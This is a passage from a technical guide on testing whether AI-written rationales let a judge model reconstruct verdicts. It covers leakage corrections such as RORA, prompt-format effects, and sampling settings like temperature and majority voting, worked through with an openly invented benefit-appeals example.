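A judge that sees only the rationale can name the verdict by luck, and in the appeals it often would. Hase and colleagues' questions had three possible answers, so a blind guess would be right about a third of the time. In the appeals, a judge that ignored the rationales and always answered "refused" would be right in 300 of the 400 cases, and all 300 would count as leaking. The two groups would then be the refusals and the allowances. With the gaps given earlier for those groups, 4 points and 28 points, the "leakage-adjusted" score would be 16, which is higher than the raw gap and unrelated to leakage.

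The total of 320 is therefore not enough to show that the rationales leak, and the tester also needs the count for each verdict. If the rationale-only judge matched 250 of the 300 refusals and 70 of the 100 allowances, it averaged 77% across the two verdicts. A constant answer would average 50%, so some rationales must be giving the verdict away. Letting the judge reply "cannot tell" when it sees only the rationale would remove many of the lucky matches. The tester could also group the cases by the judge's probability instead of its answer. Hase and colleagues tried this with 2 to 100 groups after calibrating the probabilities, and their scores typically changed by less than a point.

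The non-leaking group is also biased. With only two verdicts, an appeal enters this group when the judge reads the rationale and names the opposite of the AI's verdict. The group will therefore contain disproportionately many rationales that point to the wrong verdict, so a negative gap in it is unsurprising.

A more basic problem is that the leaking group's gap still includes the leakage. Suppose 320 of the invented rationales said only "refused" or "allowed", and the other 80 were blank and changed nothing. The gap would be about 22 points in the leaking group and zero in the other, for a score of 11. A producer that gave no reasons would therefore score higher than the one that did, which scored 5.3. If every rationale leaks, there is no second group to average, so the score is undefined. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent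 leakage can overwhelm the averaging even when some rationales don't leak. Researchers have kept using the score. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024), for example, applies it to the step-by-step reasoning of prompted models.

### RORA and other later methods

One response to this problem was REV, the measure from Chen and colleagues that compares a rationale with an empty restatement of the case and answer. Another is RORA, which keeps the input-only control and tries, in three steps, to train a judge that cannot use words that leak the verdict.

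First, the researchers train a very small model to predict the verdict from the rationale alone, and measure how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset. They keep the model weak because they assume it can then pick up giveaway words but not follow an argument. Next, a second model rewrites the words that contribute most, making one copy of the rationale for each possible verdict. Every copy keeps the correct verdict as its label. In the appeals, one copy of a rationale for a refusal might end "so the appeal fails" and another "so the appeal succeeds". Finally, the judge trains on all the copies together, with a penalty if the best way to predict the verdict differs between sets of copies. The words that change between copies no longer reliably predict the verdict, so the judge has to use the rest. The score is the log probability this judge assigns to the verdict,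 minus the log probability assigned by a judge trained on the case alone.

On the yes/no questions, Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with the same calculation without the three steps, and with the leakage-adjusted score:

| Rationale | Log-probability gain, unadjusted | Leakage-adjusted score (as a share) | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts written by people | 0.121 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.119 |
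| Question and answer merged into one statement | 0.505 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.038 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared. RORA gives the facts almost the same score with or without the answer attached, and scores both well above the two empty rationales. The leakage-adjusted score ranks the merged statement above the real facts.

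RORA's advantage is less clear for ordinary rationales. Jiang and colleagues had people rate rationales by four language models on 229 questions. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the raters did, and so did the plain accuracy gap, with gains of 31.6, 31.1, 12.1 and 7.1 points. The leakage-adjusted score swapped the top two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. None of these rationales was written to score well by restating the answer, and in that situation the plain gap ranked the models well enough.

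RORA would be hard to apply to the appeals. It requires training several models, and 400 verdicts are too few for that. Its settings also need care, because too strong a penalty pushes every score towards zero. It may also flag a real reason as a leak. If late appeals nearly always fail, "late" predicts the verdict as well as "refused" does, and the small model will flag it. The rewriting model is given both the case and the verdict, so it may restore "late" when the file shows the dates. It has less information for restoring a phrase such as "the excuse is not convincing", which records the producer's own judgement.

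Another response is to change the test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have the judge predict the answer to a changed question with the original answer in view, as Mayne and colleagues do, so a rationale gets no credit for restating it. They also select changed questions on which the judge and producer disagree about the correct answer, which limits how much the judge's prior helps. Hase devised the leakage-adjusted score but now uses a test that doesn't need it, which is some evidence that leakage is hard to correct for afterwards. An auditor who has only past decisions and cannot query the producer again still has to attempt that correction.

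### Deleting the verdict

Removing the sentence that states the verdict is only a partial remedy. It eliminates "The appeal is refused" but leaves phrases that imply the same verdict, such as "the original decision must stand" or "the appellant has not met the test". In the READER study mentioned earlier, a simple classifier could still predict the verdicts after the researchers deleted the words "AI" and "human".

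Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, shows that the words left in a rationale after verdict words are removed can favour one verdict over another. He tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, on claims that fact-checkers had marked as supported or refuted. He had the model write justifications for the wrong verdict, masked about twenty giveaway words and phrases (such as "true", "refuted" and "no evidence"), and had it fill in the verdict again. The new verdict matched the justification 85.6% of the time when the justification was for "refuted", but only 26.6% of the time when it was for "supported". Devasier attributes this to words such as "hoax" and "satire" that remained in the refutations, whereas "confirmed" means little once the words around it are gone. He thinks the model may also be biased towards judging claims under scrutiny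 false, an effect that an input-only run would help to measure. Refusals and allowances could differ in the same way, so a tester who deletes verdict words should report the gap for each verdict.

A visible blank creates further clues. Jiang and colleagues give the example of English negation, which changes the verb's form. In "the appellant [blank] show good cause", the blank almost certainly hides "did not", since otherwise the verb would be "showed". In pilot experiments, their models learned to exploit such patterns.

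Cutting the rationale off just before it first gives the verdict avoids blanks. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with the long reasoning that models write before they answer. They divided each reasoning text into ten parts, gave four weaker models the problem with progressively more of the text, and made them answer immediately. On competition mathematics problems, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the reasoning stated the answer. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, 64.4% came before that point, and the weaker models already differed in accuracy when they had seen no reasoning, so much of their success probably came from their own knowledge. The input-only control removes that part of their success. Logic puzzles fell in between, with 40.1% of first correct answers coming before the full solution appeared,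 but by the time they first succeeded, the weaker models had seen an average of 82.8% of the solution's components.

In the appeals, the tester could cut each rationale before the first sentence that states or paraphrases the verdict and recompute the gap. Finding that sentence requires a model or a human reader. Cheng and colleagues could search for the exact number in the mathematics problems but needed a language model to detect answers in the other two tasks. The cut leaves no text if the producer opens with "Refused, because", and it removes any reasons that come after the verdict.

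### Renaming the verdicts

Hiding the verdicts' names behind labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1" brings the risk described earlier, that the judge gains from learning which class is which. An explanation that Poché and colleagues call "classes-as-concepts" exposed this risk. Its only concept for each class is the class's own name, so it contains no information about the classifier. When the real names were visible, it scored within 0.2 points of the no-explanation control, as expected, because it only repeated those names. When the names were hidden, it scored 13.8 points above the control and 2.2 points above the best real method.

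Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve this problem, since a synonym reveals the mapping just as well. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that reveals the mapping as a baseline in any test with hidden class names. If the real explanations don't score higher than this baseline, their scores aren't evidence that they describe the classifier.

Renaming the verdict labels to neutral terms such as "Class 0" doesn't help in a same-case test. If the judge doesn't know which class means "refused", it can't turn even an excellent rationale into the right label. If the tester tells it, or provides solved examples that reveal the mapping, the sentence "the appeal is refused" still gives the verdict away. Replacing "refused" with "Class 0" inside the rationale puts the answer in the judge's prompt.

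### Good reasons also point to the verdict

A reasonable objection to all these corrections is that reasons are supposed to lead to the verdict, and a rationale that left the reader guessing would be a poor one. Hase and colleagues accept this, since most human explanations leaked the answer too. They wanted to measure the content that came with the leak. On a five-point scale, their crowd workers rated explanations an average of 0.14 points higher on the commonsense questions and 0.19 points higher on the inference task when the judge could name the answer from the explanation alone. The ratings showed no clear relation to the leakage-adjusted score.

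The rationale-only condition cannot separate rationales that restate the verdict from those that give a complete argument for it. For example, "The time limit is one month, this appeal came after three, and the appellant gave no excuse" does not state a verdict, but any judge will answer "refused", so the sorting step groups it with "The appeal is refused".

A tester can check which leaking rationales state or paraphrase the verdict and which only imply it through their reasons. Suppose 230 of the 320 leaking rationales in the invented example state or paraphrase it, with a net gain of 30 matches, and the other 90 imply it, with a net gain of 12. Adding the 80 non-leaking appeals, which have a net loss of 2, gives 170 rationales that never state the verdict and a net gain of 10, or 5.9 points. Restatement can't explain that gap, although these 170 appeals may differ from the others in ways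 that also affect it.

Every report should include the raw gap, because it measures how much more predictable the rationales make the verdicts, by whatever means. The raw gap is enough on its own if the rationale-only judge does no better than a constant answer, counting each verdict separately. Otherwise the tester should report the adjusted score beside it. This matters most when comparing producers, because the raw gap favours whichever one ends every rationale with its verdict. Hase and colleagues gave a single averaged score, but the gap and size of each of the two groups are more informative, and should replace the average when one group has only a handful of cases.

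The invented producer's entry would list a raw gap of 10.0 points (± 3.8), a gap of 13.1 (± 4.2) on the 320 leaking appeals, a gap of −2.5 (± 8.5) on the 80 non-leaking appeals, and an adjusted score of 5.3 (± 4.7). The result on the 80 non-leaking appeals is consistent with anything from a harm of 11 points to a benefit of 6. Narrowing that margin to ± 3.8 would take about 400 non-leaking appeals, which means testing about 2,000 in total, since one in five of this producer's appeals is non-leaking.

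## How prompt format changes the gap

Every gap so far in the invented example came from one pair of prompts. The tester made the control by deleting the line that held the rationale. Other reasonable ways to lay out the same material can change the gap, even if the rationales stay the same.

| Template (invented figures) | Input-only | Full-rationale | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
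| Rationale line removed from the control | 312 (78%) | 352 (88%) | 10 points | 45% |
| Control has a field reading "Rationale: not provided" | 288 (72%) | 352 (88%) | 16 points | 57% |
| Case placed last, after any rationale | 324 (81%) | 348 (87%) | 6 points | 32% |

The "not provided" field costs the control judge 24 matches and does nothing to the other judge, which has a rationale in that place. Putting the case last gains the control judge 12 matches and costs the other judge 4. In general,

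change in gap = change in full-rationale share − change in baseline

which is 0 − (−6) = +6 points for the "not provided" field and −1 − 3 = −4 points for the case placed last. A template that raised both shares by 4 points would leave the raw gap at 10, although the normalised gap would rise from 45% to 56%.

The interval of 6.2 to 13.8 points calculated earlier doesn't account for differences between templates, because all three use the same 400 appeals. If the "not provided" field made the control judge lose 24 of its earlier matches and changed nothing else, the 6-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the choice of appeals doesn't explain it.

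### How far wording moves a judge's answers

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone could shift a language model's accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. Models have changed a lot since then, so recent measurements of judges are a better guide.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each item with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. It also repeated prompts unchanged to subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points more than repetition did when judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, the task most like ruling on an appeal. The extra drop was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages and 18.1 for rating summaries from 1 to 5. Judges varied widely. On the factual statements, Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer under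 both wordings 98% of the time, compared with 80% for Magistral Small.

With two possible verdicts, every changed answer turns a match into a miss or a miss into a match. A 5.7-point loss of agreement corresponds to changed answers on about 23 of the 400 appeals. If all 23 changes went the same way, the match rate would move by 5.7 points. If this happened in both conditions but in opposite directions, the gap would move by more than 11 points. If the changes cancelled out, the gap would stay the same. Agreement figures therefore give only a rough upper limit on how much the gap moved.

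In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with five wordings of each judge's instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement fell from 0.89 for identical prompts to 0.24 across wordings. Their results for yes/no questions are hard to reconcile, since agreement was only 0.21 but the standard wording matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases. Verdicts did not agree more when the wordings were closer in meaning. No feature of the wording, such as giving the judge a role, consistently improved agreement across models, so a tester can't pick a safe template by reading it.

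None of these studies compared a judge with and without a rationale. Mayne and colleagues came closer when they varied the role in the producer's prompt (a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, for example) and found raw gains of 7.3 to 8.5 points. But changing that prompt can change the producer's verdicts and explanations, and they kept the judge's prompt the same. No published study seems to have tested several judge templates with and without the rationale on the same cases. The reasons below for expecting prompt format to affect the two conditions unequally come from related experiments, and the size of most of those effects is unknown.

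### A layout change that moved the conditions unequally

The best available evidence comes from Poché and colleagues, who compared two layouts of the same material with Qwen-3.5-9B as the judge. The old layout listed all the example texts, then any explanations, then all the classifier's answers, and asked for 20 predictions in one reply. It marked each concept's importance with plus and minus signs. The new layout kept each example together with its answer and explanation, replaced the signs with phrases such as "Highly supportive", and asked for one prediction at a time.

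The new layout raised scores significantly for eight of the ten prompt types, five of which hid the class names. The score didn't change significantly for the control that gives only the task and the class names, and it fell for the matching prompt that adds descriptions of the concepts that matter for each class. The measured benefit of those descriptions therefore probably shrank, although their content was the same. Three things changed at once, so it's unclear from this comparison which of them was responsible.

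The effect also varied by dataset. Of 60 combinations of dataset and prompt type, 26 had significantly higher scores under the new layout and 7 had significantly lower ones. These score changes imply that some gaps moved, but the researchers did not set out to measure the gap.

The ranking of the configurations was more stable than the scores, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two layouts. That may reassure a tester who only wants to know which of several producers gives the best explanations, but rankings have been less stable on other tasks. When Subasic and colleagues had a judge mark four models' answers for correctness, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, though they never changed on one of the study's dialogue tasks.

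Poché and colleagues also tried to stop the judge from solving the case itself by telling it to simulate a text classifier and reproduce the classifier's output even where the judge would disagree. Scores generally fell, perhaps because a judge that guesses at another model's mistakes without evidence makes more mistakes of its own. The instruction may do less harm when the judge has a rationale to follow, in which case it would widen the gap by lowering the baseline. A tester who uses the instruction should put it in both prompts and also run both without it.

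### Empty fields and leftover instructions

A control judge that reads "Rationale: not provided" may conclude that the producer gave no reasons, that its decision was therefore defective, and that the appeal probably succeeded. It may also decline to answer because the prompt seems incomplete. Deleting the field avoids both problems if the tester also deletes every other mention of a rationale.

Mentions of the explanation elsewhere in a judge prompt are easy to overlook. One of the judge prompts that Mayne and colleagues print, for predicting whether an employee will leave, tells the judge that it will see an analyst's reasoning and should follow it. If a tester removed only the explanation, the control judge would still have an instruction to follow reasoning it couldn't see. The two prompts in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* differ by a single line, which is good practice. But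 both tell the judge to use the reasoning reflected in the producer's answer, and in the control that answer is often a name or a date. A simple check is to show the control prompt to a colleague who hasn't seen the full version and ask whether anything seems missing.

The question can bias the control judge. In the changed-case test of Mayne and colleagues, judges without an explanation often predicted that the producer would change its answer when it didn't. GPT-5 mini did so in 21.0% of such cases and gpt-oss-20b in 35.4%. With explanations, the rates fell to 13.2% and 18.2%, which the researchers reasonably count as a benefit. But showing a judge an altered case may suggest that the answer will change. If the prompt had warned that the answer often stays the same, and this had removed the bias from both conditions, the baseline would have been higher and the explanations would have improved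 on it by less.

### Prompt length and the position of the case

The full-rationale prompt is longer than the input-only prompt, and length alone can affect a judge. To measure that effect, the tester can run a third condition that replaces the rationale with neutral filler of the same token count. For the appeals, the filler might be a description of how the benefits office handles its mail. A rationale from another appeal would not be neutral, because it argues for a verdict.

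Suppose the control judge in the invented example matches 304 verdicts with filler, compared with 312 without it. The extra length lowers its score by 2 points, which widens the gap from 10 points to 12. The 10-point gap measures what a reader gains in practice from having the rationale, including any harm from reading more text. The 12-point gap comes closer to isolating the effect of the rationale's content. Filler can distract a judge in ways that a rationale doesn't, so the filler control should supplement the plain control, not replace it.

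*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* makes this comparison in a reading-comprehension test. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the first answer of the producer, Llama-3-8B, raised the judge's share of exact matches on the second question by 16.9 points, while quoting a random sentence from the same passage raised it by 4.5. Most of the gain therefore depended on which sentence the explanation quoted. But the 4.5 points can't be attributed to length, because the judge's prompt didn't include the passage and even a random sentence showed the judge some of it.

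Position may matter for a related reason. In the control, the case can sit directly beside the final question. In the full-rationale condition, a rationale placed after the case separates the case from the question, and a rationale placed before the case is further from the question. If the judge gives most weight to what it read last, putting the case at the end would raise the baseline and reduce how much the judge uses the rationale, as in the third row of the invented table. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that two of their templates for the same task introduced the query 9% and 46% of the way through, and list this as a possible cause of instability that their design couldn't isolate. The tester can run both orders in both conditions and compare the gaps.

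### The order of the verdicts and of the reasoning

A judge that is unsure of the verdict may pick whichever one the prompt lists first. The control judge sees only the input, so it is unsure more often, and the order is likely to affect the baseline more than the full-rationale score.

Suppose the invented judge picks whichever verdict is listed first when it can't decide. Without the rationale, it can't decide on 40 appeals, of which the producer refused 30 and allowed 10. With the rationale, it can't decide on 10, of which the producer refused 7. The original prompts listed "refused" first. If "allowed" is listed first instead, the judge matches 20 fewer verdicts without the rationale and 4 fewer with it. The shares it matches fall to 73% and 87%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 14. Averaging the two orders gives a gap of 12 points.

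An earlier version of JudgeSense shows how badly a fixed option order can mislead. It always put the correct candidate first in two-way choices, and most judges appeared perfectly stable because answering "A" every time was enough. The new version presents each pair in both orders, and the median share of "A" answers was 52% for choosing between passages and 50% for responses. Those options were long texts, and the preference for one position may be weaker or stronger when the options are two one-word verdicts.

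The tester can check for order effects by running both orders in both conditions. If the judge's probabilities are available, the tester can add up each verdict's probability over the two orders and choose the verdict with the larger total. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this as one way of combining a judge's comparisons of two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, its framework cut the rate of contradictory sets of preferences from 15.2% to 4.4%. The method carries over directly, although the tested models are now old and contradictory preferences are a different problem from an unequal baseline.

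Whether the judge has to answer before or after reasoning could matter more. When the verdict must come first, a judge with the rationale already has an argument to use, while the control judge has to apply the rules to the file without writing anything down. If the template lets both reason first, the control judge probably gains more, which narrows the gap. The next section covers how long the judge reasons.

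Two prompts can accidentally differ in whether they ask the judge to reason before answering. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the template altered the majority preference in 5 of 20 comparisons (ten questions, each put to two judges). The second template rephrased the first and also added step-by-step instructions, so some of the changes may come from the reasoning rather than the wording. A tester should use the same order of reasoning and answer in both conditions, then run both with the order reversed as a check. An instruction to answer first may change little for models that reason before any visible reply.

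### Unreadable answers

Some replies contain no usable verdict. The judge may refuse, answer that it can't tell, name both verdicts or reach the length limit before giving one. Counting these replies as misses lowers the score more in whichever condition produces more of them, as with GPT-4.1 on the changed-quantifier questions.

This could explain the drop to 288 matches with the "not provided" field. Suppose the control judge declined to answer on 30 appeals, of which it had previously matched 24, and its other answers stayed the same. On the remaining 370 appeals, it matches 288, or 77.8%. If the full-rationale judge matches 325 of the same 370, the gap is 37/370, or 10 points, the same as with the line removed. The extra 6 points would then come from counting unanswered appeals as errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' argument that much of the prompt sensitivity in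 the literature similarly comes from rigid matching of answers.

Dropping unreadable replies can skew the baseline, because a judge is more likely to decline the hard cases. The tester can bound the effect by counting the 30 replies first as misses and then as matches. The baseline then lies between 72% and 79.5%, and the gap between 16 and 8.5 points. Requiring a verdict on every case removes most of this uncertainty.

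One judge's rate of unreadable answers can vary sharply between tasks. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet gave no malformed replies when it rated summaries and 0.8% when it checked factual statements. When it chose between passages, 22.4% of its replies were malformed and another 24.7% were refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from malformed replies and gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens, because a tight limit cuts off judges that write a preamble. Poché and colleagues excluded unreadable answers and scored a group of 20 only if at least 14 were usable. Fewer than 1% were unusable, so these rules made little difference. A report should give the number of refusals, malformed replies and cut-off replies in each condition, even when all are zero.

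### The form of the rationale

The rationale's format affects only the full-rationale condition. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared six forms of explanation for the answers of three small models. A program that measures which parts of the passage influenced the answer produced four of the forms, and the models wrote the other two. The control prompt was the same for all six. Gains are measured as increases in the share of exact matches, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

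| Form of explanation | Average words (Llama) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | 10 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 36 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence plus its key words | 45 | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 31 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 26 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
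| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 31 | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Length doesn't explain the differences, since two forms that both averaged 31 words for Llama gained 1.7 and 24.0 points. Granularity matters, since whole sentences helped the judge a good deal and single words hardly at all. The third row is the most troubling for a tester because it only adds a short remark about which words mattered most to what is in the second row, and for Llama that remark roughly halved the gain.

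Even useless explanations disturbed the judge's answers. For Llama, the single-word form corrected 58 of the judge's 1,204 predictions and spoiled 62.

These gains come partly from passage text that the control judge never had, so they overstate how much the same explanations would help a judge with the full case. In the same study, Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models, so most of what the judge learned was about the passage rather than about Llama.

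The gains also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, Llama gained only 3.9 points from the most influential sentence, but still gained 17.9 from the reasoning written before the answer. DeepSeek-R1 labeled questions unanswerable much more often than GPT-5 mini did, particularly when given the rewritten explanations.

For the appeals, the judge should read each rationale exactly as the producer wrote it. A tester who summarises the rationales, turns them into bullet points or has another model polish them is testing the edited version. If one producer writes a paragraph and another fills in a form, the difference between their gaps may come partly from the layout. Asking both for the same format before they rule is safer than converting the rationales afterwards.

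### A procedure for testing several templates

The tester can't remove every effect of format, but can measure how much the gap depends on it:

1. Before the test, write three to five templates that differ in layout and wording. Try them on appeals outside the test set, and check that every template asks for the same decision. In the withdrawn version of JudgeSense, one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less stable than it was.
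2. For each template, make the control by removing the rationale and every reference to it. Keep the verdict order, the place for reasoning, the answer format and the token limit the same in both conditions.
3. Run every appeal through every template in both conditions and with both verdict orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item only one pair of their five wordings, so their data can't show whether one wording is more stable than another. For the 400 appeals, three templates require 4,800 replies.
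4. Add a filler control for at least one template.
5. Report both shares, the gap and the unreadable answers for each template, then the range of the gaps. The invented producer's gap runs from 6 to 16 points, with a median of 10. An interval for the average gap should treat all the replies on one appeal as a cluster, as it would with several judges.
6. Never tune one condition alone. If the tester improves the full-rationale prompt until the judge reaches 88% and leaves the control at its first draft, the gap includes the tester's effort. Picking the best score in each condition is no better. In the invented table that gives 88 − 81 = 7 points, which compares two different templates. Any change to one prompt has to go into its partner, and the tester then has to run both again.

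## How sampling settings change the gap

A tester can run the same two prompts through the same judge twice and get different gaps, because the verdict depends partly on how the software picks each token from the judge's probabilities. The sampling settings determine how it picks, how many answers the tester draws and how much the judge may write before answering. Each setting can change the gap by several points, even though the rationales stay the same.

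### Temperature

Temperature controls how closely the pick follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a judge that gives "refused" a probability of 0.60 will answer "refused" 60% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answer, and at zero the judge should always give it. With two possible verdicts, if *p* is the judge's probability for the producer's verdict, the chance of a match at temperature *T* is

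*p*ᵀ = *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

where *p*ᵀ is a label for the rescaled probability, not a power. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares both probabilities, so 0.60 becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and 0.95 becomes 0.997. Suppose a rationale raises the judge's probability from 0.60 to 0.95. The gap on such appeals is 35 points at temperature 1 and about 30 at 0.5. At zero there is no gap, because the judge names the producer's verdict every time in both conditions.

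On other appeals a lower temperature widens the gap:

| Probability of the producer's verdict, without and with the rationale | Gap at temperature 1 | Gap at 0.5 | Gap at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.95 | 35 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 10 points | 20 points | 100 points |
| 0.20 → 0.40 | 20 points | 25 points | 0 points |

At temperature zero, a rationale affects the gap only if it moves the judge's probability for a verdict across 50%. At temperature 1, the gap is the average change in probability. Both measurements are legitimate, but they can differ substantially. Suppose the 312 and 352 matches in the invented example came from runs at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the control judge might lose 30 matches by drawing its less likely verdict and gain 10 the same way, for a total of 292. The judge with the rationales gives its more likely verdicts higher probabilities,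 so it might lose only 12 and gain 4, for a total of 344. The gap would then be 13 points instead of 10.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can shift the average score. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly across questions, from one third to 1. Its expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. If a control judge behaved like that and the full-rationale judge was nearly certain of every verdict, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would narrow the gap by about 8 points.

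A related setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the program picks one. With top-p at 0.8, the program keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8. A judge that assigns 0.95 to its likelier verdict then always gives that verdict, while a judge that assigns 0.60 still gives its likelier verdict only 60% of the time. The gap grows from 35 points to 40, with the temperature still at 1.

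These calculations apply to a judge that answers immediately. If it reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula predicts the result.

Studies of real judges generally find that temperature affects individual answers more than averages. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models repeatedly chose between pairs of good responses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of answers that differed from the judge's usual choice from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 models mark essays. Using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending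 on the judge, but moved the average mark by less than 1% of the scale. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) similarly found that the typical spread of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the average scores ranked the responses equally well.

Two Qwen3 judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) are exceptions to this pattern, because measures of their inconsistency hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

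Stable average marks are only partial evidence that a reconstruction test will be stable. Essay marks that are too high can cancel out those that are too low, but if a judge usually matches the producer, random changes to its verdicts will lower its match rate. The drop will probably be larger in the input-only condition, where the judge is less sure. None of these studies compared a judge with and without a rationale.

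### Majority voting

Some testers run each prompt several times and take the commonest verdict. With five independent draws, the chance that the majority matches the producer is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If a rationale raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.80, the majority's chance of a match rises from 0.68 to 0.94, so voting widens the gap from 20 points to 26. If the rationale raises *p* from 0.80 to 0.95, the majority's chance rises from 0.94 to 0.999, so voting narrows the gap from 15 points to about 6.

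Voting pushes probabilities away from 50% and magnifies differences most among those near 50%. A small change in *p* changes the probability of a five-draw majority by 30*p*²(1 − *p*)² times as much. That factor is 1.9 at *p* = 0.5 and drops below 1 when *p* is above 0.76 or below 0.24. Voting therefore widens the rise from 0.60 to 0.80, most of which falls where the factor is above 1. It shrinks the rise from 0.80 to 0.95, because the control judge's majority is already right 94% of the time at 0.80 and the rationale can add little.

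Adding more draws eventually shrinks the gap. When single-draw accuracy is 0.60 in one condition and 0.80 in the other, the gap falls back to 23 points with eleven draws. With enough draws it disappears, because the majority is then right in both conditions. For a judge that answers immediately, a majority vote over very many draws gives the same result as temperature zero.

The alternative is averaging, which scores each appeal by the share of draws that match. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 then gives an expected gap of 20 points for any number of draws. Wang notes that, of the usual ways to reduce this noise, only averaging and fixing the random seed leave the expected score unchanged.

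*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends majority voting with at least ten draws. A single answer agreed with the majority of 50 draws 86.6% of the time, and voting took 11 draws to reach 95% agreement. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 draws weren't enough to reach 95%. Voting makes sense for someone who needs one dependable verdict on each question, but a tester measuring a gap needs only the two match rates and should average each over the draws.

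### Reasoning budget

Many models can reason at length before answering, and testers can often choose how much. A control judge allowed to reason longer can compare the dates, apply the rules and work out what it would otherwise have learned from the rationale. The baseline then rises and the gap narrows, even though the rationales are as informative as before.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning helps small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two responses. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79% to 90%, for less than twice the computation. Combining three answers without reasoning tripled the computation and added only about 1 point. Reasoning added about 19 points on difficult chat comparisons and on reasoning problems, but only 1 point on ordinary chat. Even with reasoning, the smallest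 model stayed below 50% in two of the four categories. The temperature differed slightly between the two modes (0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without), but that is unlikely to explain differences of this size.

In their tests on safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% with reasoning alone and 95.3% with written criteria and no reasoning. Benefit appeals also depend on written rules, so reasoning may raise the baseline less if the prompt already contains those rules.

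These accuracies are measured against the correct answer, whereas a baseline counts agreement with the producer, mistakes included. Take the invented panel that found 340 of the 400 rulings correct and 60 wrong:

| Control judge (invented figures) | Matches on the 340 correct rulings | Matches on the 60 wrong rulings | Baseline | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 284 | 28 | 312 (78%) | 316 (79%) |
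| With reasoning | 318 | 10 | 328 (82%) | 368 (92%) |

Reasoning makes the judge 13 points more accurate but raises the input-only baseline by only 4 points, because the judge no longer makes some of the same mistakes as the producer. If the full-rationale judge's matches rise from 352 to 356, the gap between that judge and the baseline falls from 10 points to 7.

In a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong rulings, reasoning could lower the baseline instead. At the rates in the table, the control judge would match about 65% of the verdicts without reasoning and 55% with it.

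The full-rationale score could also rise or fall. A judge that reasons may follow a complicated rationale better, or it may detect that the producer misread a date and give the correct verdict, which would not match the producer's. Length may also affect its verdicts less. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse response with extra words, the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

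The net effect on the gap is unknown. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test judges with and without rationales. Poché and colleagues tested judges with and without explanations, but used only judges that don't reason. Mayne and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two producers, but not of the judges. More effort made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more useful and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's.

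Until someone measures how the amount of reasoning affects the gap, a tester should run both conditions with little reasoning and again with a lot. The token limit has to be generous because a control judge may need more text to reach a verdict than a judge that starts with an argument. A tight limit could therefore cut off more of the control judge's answers and lower the baseline.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

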